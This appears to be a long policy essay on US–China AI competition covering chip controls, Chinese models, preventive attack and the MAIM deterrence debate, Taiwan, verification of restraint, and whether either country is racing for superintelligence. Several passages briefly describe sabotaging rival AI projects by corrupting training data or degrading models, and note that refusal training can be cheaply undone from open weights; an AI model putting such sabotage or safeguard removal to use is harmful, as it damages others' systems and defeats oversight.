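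He was right that China would compete, and partly right about the chips. Chinese products made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. But China still can't make enough chips. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, its factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises costs. The consultant Paul Triolo says in Egypt Independent that Chinese AI developers "can't get the volume" from domestic chipmakers. So far, chips rather than electricity have held China back. There is still a little time for the forecast to come true, and Chinese foundries hope to increase advanced production fivefold within a year or two.

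DeepSeek built good models cheaply, but that did not make export controls irrelevant. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that DeepSeek tuned V4 to run on Huawei chips, but US officials say it trained the model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. The officials could be wrong, but DeepSeek's technical report gives some reason to believe them, because it doesn't name the training chips and the report on the previous model did. Chan seems about right that the controls have slowed China in the near term without stopping it, and that they may speed up its chip industry later.

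### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) describes one future in which the United States has a commanding lead and another in which China remains a close competitor and authoritarian governments help set the rules for AI. Anthropic sees compute as the critical bottleneck, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* explains, and thinks democracies have only a limited time to secure their advantage.

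Anthropic would gain commercially from the policies this argument supports. Chinese open-weight models compete with its products at much lower prices, and Chinese companies have distilled its models. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and compares its policy papers to religious dogma. This criticism is harsh, since the November delays are some evidence for Anthropic's view of compute. The claim that 2028 is a turning point is much weaker. By the calculation above, even doubling the American compute advantage would add only about three months to the lead, unless AI research became self-reinforcing or China also lost access to American ideas.

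### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, good and easy to customise. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among their examples. The chairs consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

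Chinese models already lead by some measures of use. Chan told Congress in April that developers had downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 85 trillion tokens there, or about 33 million a second, which would occupy only 33,000 chips at the earlier round figure of 1,000 tokens a second per chip. Most customers of OpenAI and Anthropic don't go through OpenRouter, and Chan says American companies earn far more from their models.

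It is also unclear which country gains when an American company uses a Chinese model. If Airbnb runs Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, Airbnb benefits and Alibaba may earn nothing. This strengthens the American economy if Ding is right that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. But American developers lose revenue that could have paid for chips and research. American companies also become dependent on Chinese developers, who could stop publishing new versions or could have hidden a weakness in the weights.

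### What to watch in 2027

The most informative trend will be how GLM-5.5, Kimi K4 and their successors compare with contemporary American models on long, private tests. If Chinese companies have by then lost most of their access to distillation and to rented American chips, but still trail the frontier by no more than about six months, the American lead is probably shrinking. If the lag passes nine months, which is DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag without distillation, and grows with each release, that would suggest the American advantage is compounding.

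Measuring the lead in months could mislead if American progress has really become twice as fast, because a six-month lag would then mean twice the gap in capability. CAISI's scale avoids this problem because it measures capability rather than time. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the best American model is 800 points ahead of its Chinese rival at the end of 2027, the lead will have grown a great deal, even if the lag is still six months.

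## Would a rival attack, sabotage or bargain?

A lead in AI can grow into dominance only if rivals let it. A government that saw the American lead growing could try to destroy the leading project, secretly sabotage it or strike a deal. It could also keep copying American models, as Chinese companies do now.

### Why a state might attack early

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It can tempt even a government that has no quarrel with the rival today. If the rival will be able to dictate terms in five years, its promises of good behaviour mean little now, because nobody will be able to enforce them then. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and because of it the weaker state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

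Nuclear weapons make fighting much less attractive. Suppose a government considers foreign domination and nuclear war equally bad. An attack then makes sense only if it lowers the chance of domination by more than it raises the chance of nuclear war:

chance of domination × share of that chance the attack removes > added chance of nuclear war

The figures below are only illustrations.

| Action | Share of the danger it removes | Added chance of nuclear war | Chance of domination needed to justify it |
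|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike on a few large data centres | 60% | 20% | 33% |
| Missile strike on many hardened data centres | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Secret sabotage | 20% | 2% | 10% |

With these numbers, a government would have to see at least a one-in-three chance of being dominated before it fired missiles at a few large data centres. If the rival had spread out and hardened its sites, even a government certain of being dominated would barely be justified in striking. Secret sabotage achieves less, but a government that thought domination much less likely might still try it.

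A visible intelligence explosion could quickly push a government past these thresholds, because it would make domination seem more likely and leave little time to check whether the fear was justified. Rendall and colleagues think that if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself, leaders might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) advises Washington to plan for threats of military action against an American project, including nuclear strikes, in as much detail as it planned for nuclear war during the Cold War.

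The United States could also be the attacker. At least one American analyst has argued that Washington should consider striking the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, even before China finishes building it.

### Why RAND considers an attack unlikely

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper, studied when the prospect of AGI might lead to war. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four conditions it considers most important:

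- the shift in power that a government expects
- how well the available kinds of attack would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether the government thinks that a stronger rival would inevitably fight it or make excessive demands

The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will quickly bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and that the first state to build it will keep its advantage. Leaders rarely hold all these beliefs at once. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up. Weisiger similarly expects the case for attacking to be weaker if being first to AGI brings only small gains. Even a frightened government may find that a strike would only delay its rival, or that retaliation would be worse than the danger it fears. RAND's paper concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

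Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the three countries they attacked had nuclear weapons. No state has made a comparable peacetime attack on a nuclear power. Data centres are already military targets, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. But Iran was already at war, and neither the Emirates nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons.

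RAND's paper finds that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than one trying to prevent a monopoly. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do and could use it in the attack, while a state without AGI would have to risk war based on a forecast of what AGI could do.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will transform the world may make them more willing to attack, but leaders who are kept ignorant might discover the danger suddenly and have to decide in a hurry.

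### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, states would not try to gain AI dominance because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project.

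A rival could start quietly, with insiders who corrupt training data or hackers who make a model worse. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and then fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe large AI projects are already vulnerable enough for the threat of such attacks to work. To keep any conflict limited, they want states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

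Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that such threats would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. A state can see nuclear missiles coming, knows who fired them and can be confident of hitting back. Under MAIM, it has to act earlier, on a guess about what a rival's research will lead to. This comparison draws partly on Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr's *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

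**Red lines.** A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask which step would make China attack. An unsigned comment under their article, apparently from one of the paper's authors, suggests a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The commenter expects this stage to last months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. But research is being automated gradually, so a government that waited for full automation might act only after much of the acceleration it feared had happened. METR already credits AI with most of a recent doubling in Anthropic's speed, although people still direct the work.

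In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis starts from the general requirements of deterrence: the state making the threat must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing anyone who crosses it. He finds that MAIM as proposed does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. He contrasts it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for a treaty to halt frontier AI. Members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules, and the treaty would at least give everyone the same red line.

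In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But Delaney also notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they could have accurate intelligence about an American project and still dismiss it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that national security officials will understand the stakes. They add that even allies would have reason to fear a project that let AI design its successors with little human oversight, since anyone could lose control of it.

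**Vulnerable data centres.** A state whose data centre is attacked can rebuild it or move its training elsewhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large data centres to become unnecessary eventually, as algorithms improve and developers learn to train models across many sites. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 1,600 in four years.

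Another defender of MAIM, commenting on the same article, accepts this problem and concludes that states should keep their projects vulnerable. They could concentrate their chips in known places and threaten to attack any large underground data centre during construction. RAND's paper instead recommends dispersed and hardened data centres, because an attack is less tempting when it is unlikely to work. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. Either arrangement might be stable once in place, but moving from exposed sites to hardened ones could be dangerous. In the table above, a rival would see its strike becoming less useful each month and might attack while it still could.

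Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of attacking. The United States could make this more likely by threatening massive retaliation. A defender of MAIM concedes that this is a plausible way around it, but a destabilising one.

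Secrecy also makes sabotage a poor deterrent. Hidden sabotage carries the least risk of war, but a developer that blames a failed training run on a software bug learns nothing about its rival's red lines. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to reveal what it did or show convincingly what it could do, and either gives the victim a reason to retaliate and a chance to fix the weakness.

These criticisms count more against MAIM as a stable peace than against its prediction of sabotage. States may well sabotage each other's AI projects without ever agreeing on limits. The defender of MAIM also suggests that a rival could steal a model instead of sabotaging it, since either would narrow the gap. Theft is probably more attractive, because the thief also gains a model.

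### Taiwan

China could slow American AI without attacking American territory by blockading or invading Taiwan. Taiwan is home to TSMC, which did about 90% of the world's contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war.

A war would ruin an industry that both sides need, so some people expect this dependence to act as a "silicon shield" that keeps the peace. The shield now gives China less reason for restraint, because American export controls already deny Chinese companies the best AI chips from Taiwan. A halt in production would therefore hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, although Chinese developers would still lose smuggled and rented Nvidia chips, and Chinese manufacturers would lose many ordinary chips. American dependence also gives Washington a strong reason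 to defend Taiwan.

Stopping production would be a slow way to catch up, because the United States would keep the chips it already has. If the American stock stayed at nine units while China started with one, made 0.3 in the first year and doubled its production every year, China would need almost five years to catch up. A war would probably disrupt Chinese factories too, and TSMC's plant in Arizona could replace some of the American supply. Capturing the Taiwanese factories would not help China much either, since they depend on foreign parts and engineers, including ASML's.

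A blockade of Taiwan would look more useful to Beijing if it believed an intelligence explosion was about to begin and the leader needed many more chips to sustain it. Moving chip production to the United States would make Taiwan a less valuable target, but it would also weaken one American reason for defending it. AI is unlikely to be the main cause of a war over the island, because Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there.

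### How a leader could promise restraint

A bargain would have to overcome the commitment problem. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could show that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if AI made that easy. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

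The simplest method is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. In Patell and Guest's basic model, this restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from dominance. If it values dominance at 100 and the reputation it would lose at 20, it will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough and then break it. A dominant state would also have less to fear from other countries' disapproval, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing.

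Spending money to prove good intentions works no better, because an aggressive government would spend as much as a peaceful one to avoid a preventive war and gain the chance to dominate later. Even a sincere government can't guarantee that its successors will share its intentions, or that its own won't change once it has overwhelming power.

A deposit is more promising because the United States would lose it if it broke its word. The United States could keep AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, while the host stood ready to destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But the deposit would have to be very large. If the United States had nine units of compute to China's one, it would have to keep eight abroad for their loss to leave the two countries level. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and warn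 that a state with superintelligence might take its chips back.

The United States could also limit what its AI and weapons can do. Developers could train models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, although users often get around such refusals. Engineers might build "active shields", weapons that work only after an enemy attacks, but both sides would have a reason to feed these weapons false evidence about whether an attack had happened. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would be easier to trust, because it only has to detect its own location.

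Changing American law would be less ambitious. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike and could demand earlier notice of covert operations. These rules would make it harder to decide on an attack in secret, but new rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that the weapons were nearly ready.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent open war, even if it doesn't end covert attacks. Suppose Chinese leaders see an 80% chance that AI can bring dominance, an 80% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 60% chance that it would use its power to crush China. Multiplied together, these give a 38% chance of disaster, which is above the illustrative threshold for a missile strike. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 40%, the chance of disaster would fall to about 26%, which is below that threshold but still well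 above the 10% at which secret sabotage made sense.

### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors could check the number and location of chips more easily than a government's intentions. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 140 megawatts, so satellite images, electricity records and chip sales would probably reveal it. A cluster of 1,000 needs only 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors might therefore be able to rule out an undeclared frontier training run, but not a small group secretly improving a finished model.

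Patell and Guest explain that to trust a promise of restraint, rivals would have to know that no secret advanced systems exist and that the known ones can't or won't help crush them. Testing a model gives limited assurance, because anyone with its weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. A model that refuses to design weapons might still help build a more dangerous successor, or invent an ordinary technology with military uses. Close inspection could also teach a rival how to build better AI.

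Chips with built-in limits could enforce some rules without showing inspectors everything, but the technology may take several years to develop. For now, inspectors could check a limit on the number of chips or the size of training runs more easily than a promise not to seek dominance. The limit would still need regular tightening, because better algorithms would let developers do more with the same chips.

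### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

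OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. An agreed score could in principle give states the clear red line that MAIM lacks.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks well. These objections are serious for an agreement between companies and more serious for one between states. A government that might attack over a score would need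 to trust the measurement, and a rival could stay under the limit while making its models more dangerous in other ways.

Governments back the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, but it commits them to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* notes that the declaration sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign, so the declaration can't settle their rivalry, although sharing warnings might keep some accidents from being mistaken for attacks.

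On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). A UN framework could include both the United States and China, but it would reduce the danger of preventive war only if they agreed on limits and each could check that the other was keeping to them. A year is very little time to reach such an agreement.

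### Signs of what a rival will do

China's main responses so far have been copying, smuggling, diplomatic protests and support for its own chipmakers. These take fewer resources and carry less risk than an attack, and Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. China's response to the American restrictions of November 2026 will show how it behaves when copying and renting become harder. If it limits mineral exports and then offers to lift the limits in return for chips, it is probably still bargaining.

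Repeated, unexplained failures in training runs, cooling systems or power supplies would be evidence of sabotage, especially if they struck one country's leading projects. But companies might hide such failures, and many would have innocent causes. Preparations for open conflict would be easier to see. For example, a government might announce which kinds of AI research it would not tolerate, put air defences around its data centres or start moving them underground.

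The best sign of a bargain would be an inspection agreement that required a real sacrifice from both sides. For example, if the United States and China let each other's inspectors count chips at their largest sites, each would give up some secrecy to reduce the other's fear.

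## Are the United States and China racing for superintelligence?

The two governments could agree on inspections much more easily if neither were trying to build superintelligence. People who call their rivalry a race may mean that the two countries compete in AI, that both are trying to build superintelligence, or that each is trying only because the other is and would stop if the other did.

Hardly anyone disputes that the United States and China compete. Even Graylin, who criticizes Washington's strategy in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real. The evidence for the other two claims is much weaker.

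### What the United States wants

Some American companies openly want to build superintelligence, and Meta has named a laboratory after it. It is harder to tell what the US government wants.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended as its top priority a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. It wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI equipment its highest purchasing priority. The closest programme so far is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the mission uses AI to speed up scientific research and does not aim to build AGI.

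Some of President Biden's senior officials worried about a race to AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and that worry partly explains the chip controls of 2022. Trump's advisers have been more divided. One, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Another, David Sacks, said that winning means a world that runs on American technology. The United States could win in that sense without building superintelligence, and selling chips abroad would help.

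In its AI action plan of July 2025, the US administration aimed for "global dominance" in AI, mainly through less regulation, faster construction of data centres and more exports. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, criticises the government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

Trump's statements in autumn 2026 were mostly about staying ahead. Rendall and colleagues quote his claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He then announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By early November, Reuters reported, he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

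Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so the task force's name is not evidence of a project to build superintelligence. The White House says Xi Jinping agreed in September to use the term too. But Xi still speaks of "artificial intelligence" in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of his November meeting with Trump.

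Rendall and colleagues think the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suggests that the US government has not consistently been racing. A government convinced that superintelligence was near would hardly have let its main rival buy good chips.

### What China wants

China's most detailed plan for AI is the AI Plus initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. Its main targets are for the use of AI, with adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 in fields such as industry, science and government. Transformer points out that the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and that its most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change.

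The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general artificial intelligence only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI, which need not be as capable as a person. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This is close to Ding's view that a state gains most by spreading a technology through its economy. Xi similarly told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications.

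Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence. These companies have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by spring 2026, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But their low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because they can't buy enough chips.

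Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Two of the most prominent, Zhu Songchun and Andrew Yao, think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. People who believe this have less reason to devote all their resources to ever larger language models.

Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chip may be the best evidence about its aims. It chose to protect Huawei's market, which makes more sense if it expects the competition to last for decades. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would have wanted every good chip it could get.

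In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing towards AGI. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. But they wrote before AI solved famous mathematical problems and broke into a hardened test network, so Chinese advisers may since have changed their minds.

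### How companies shaped the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further in "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter. It concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "When the chips are down", a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the story to get what they want from Washington. The Transformer article, by one of the paper's authors, gives many examples:

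- In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
- In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would let China take the lead.
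- In its comments on Trump's action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every one of its proposals.

AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise argues that the idea of an arms race brings American AI companies support from their government.

These examples show that the companies' warnings are poor evidence that China is racing. The warnings could still be true, since a company can profit from a true claim. Companies even use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China can't win, and Nvidia wants to sell more chips for the same stated reason.

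Company influence also can't explain everything. The Biden administration imposed chip controls that hurt Nvidia. China announced in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence officials as well as companies.

Paul Triolo, the consultant who described China's shortage of domestic chips, makes a related criticism in "A Costly Illusion of Control" (2025). Rendall and colleagues cite the essay to support their warnings that the United States might lose such a race and that racing could worsen tensions over Taiwan.

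Other critics object to the word "race" itself. An article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line, and that racing ahead often helps competitors because they can copy what the leader learns. An article for the Lowy Institute agrees that there is no clear end point and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Both objections would fail if superintelligence gave its first owner an immediate decisive advantage, because getting it first would then be the finish line.

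### Whether either would stop if the other did

The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. If Chinese laboratories stopped, the American companies would still be racing one another. Trump would accept guardrails on the condition that they not leave the United States far behind, which suggests that he might agree to more of them if China accepted the same ones.

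China would probably carry on with AI Plus even if the United States gave up AI altogether, because it wants the economic growth. China might lose much less by giving up superintelligence, since it has never made it a national goal. But neither government has publicly offered to stop if the other does, so nobody knows how either would respond.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

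Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The plan did not commit either country to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

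Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers many more decisions, but humans can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention the agreement.

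The US and Chinese leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a weaker source. Xinhua's account lists no guardrails. Trump spoke against global AI rules at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That week, the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

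Trump and Xi may soon have another chance to discuss limits. They expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

### Whether China could race in secret, or start suddenly

The Manhattan Project did not appear in any public plan, and a Chinese superintelligence project might not either. Beijing could run one on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which would use only about 6% of China's recorded computing power and could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre from outside.

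A secret project big enough to overtake the United States would be much harder to hide. Half of China's recorded computing power is about 850,000 H100-equivalents, which is half of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. A project that took that much would leave Chinese companies with far less for their customers, and people would notice. Stealing an American model would be easier to hide and need far fewer chips.

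China's aims could also change quickly. Its leaders could order companies to pool their chips within weeks, and its best models are only about six months behind American ones. The evidence that China isn't racing therefore applies only to the present. It is a reason not to start a crash programme now, but China's aims still need monitoring.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet Union's nuclear missile force. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

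This was an estimate of what Soviet industry could do if it made the effort, but many politicians and journalists treated it as a forecast. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged them by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 promising to close the "missile gap".

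Satellite photographs then showed that the United States was ahead. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was four, so the figure of 500 was more than 100 times too high. The United States already had dozens of intercontinental missiles, and more missiles on submarines.

Kennedy had sped up American missile programmes by then, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union now faced a real missile gap. It sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to narrow the gap, and then built so many at home that it overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around 1970. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under both Kennedy and Johnson, said the United States would not have built so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans better.

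The false estimate was not the only cause. The Kennedy administration settled on 1,000 Minutemen after learning that there was no gap, and Congress and the Air Force had wanted more. Soviet leaders had wanted missiles all along, but they built few of the first type because it was clumsy and slow to fuel, and waited for a better one. Anyone who took the four launchers as a sign that Moscow did not want missiles would have been badly wrong by 1970.

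Americans could repeat their mistake of 1958 by confusing what China can do with what it plans to do. They could also assume that China's present restraint is a lasting choice, when China is partly waiting for better chips.

### How the story could make itself true

A mistaken belief that China is racing for superintelligence could start a race. American officials who held it would speed up their own programmes and tighten chip controls. Chinese officials would then see a rival seeking dominance and have a reason to start their own programme, which would seem to confirm the American belief.

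There are some signs of a race. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who attended a 2025 conference in Shanghai, told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the first line of Trump's action plan, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls lead China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan.

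One remark at a conference is thin evidence of what Xi's advisers think. China already wanted to lead in AI and make its own chips before the American controls of 2022, so American policy could make a Chinese race more likely without being the only cause.

### What a Chinese race would look like

The clearest sign that China is racing for superintelligence would be a government order to pool computing power. Transformer reports no concerted move to do so, although a serious state attempt to build AGI would need it. If Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance handed over much of their capacity to one project, Beijing would be giving up some of the everyday uses of AI that its published plans call for, which it would be unlikely to do unless it expected something more valuable.

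A Chinese government racing for superintelligence would probably also buy every foreign chip it could get, even if that hurt Huawei. It might stop its best laboratories from publishing their research and model weights, as states did with nuclear research. Official plans might set a target date for AGI, or move money from spreading AI through industry to a few very large training runs.

Any one of these signs could have another explanation. A company may stop publishing its models because it wants to charge for them, and Beijing might accept more American chips as part of a trade deal. Several signs within a few months would be much harder to explain in other ways. Beijing can watch for the same signs in the United States, where an order to pool the chips of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would probably convince it that a race had begun.
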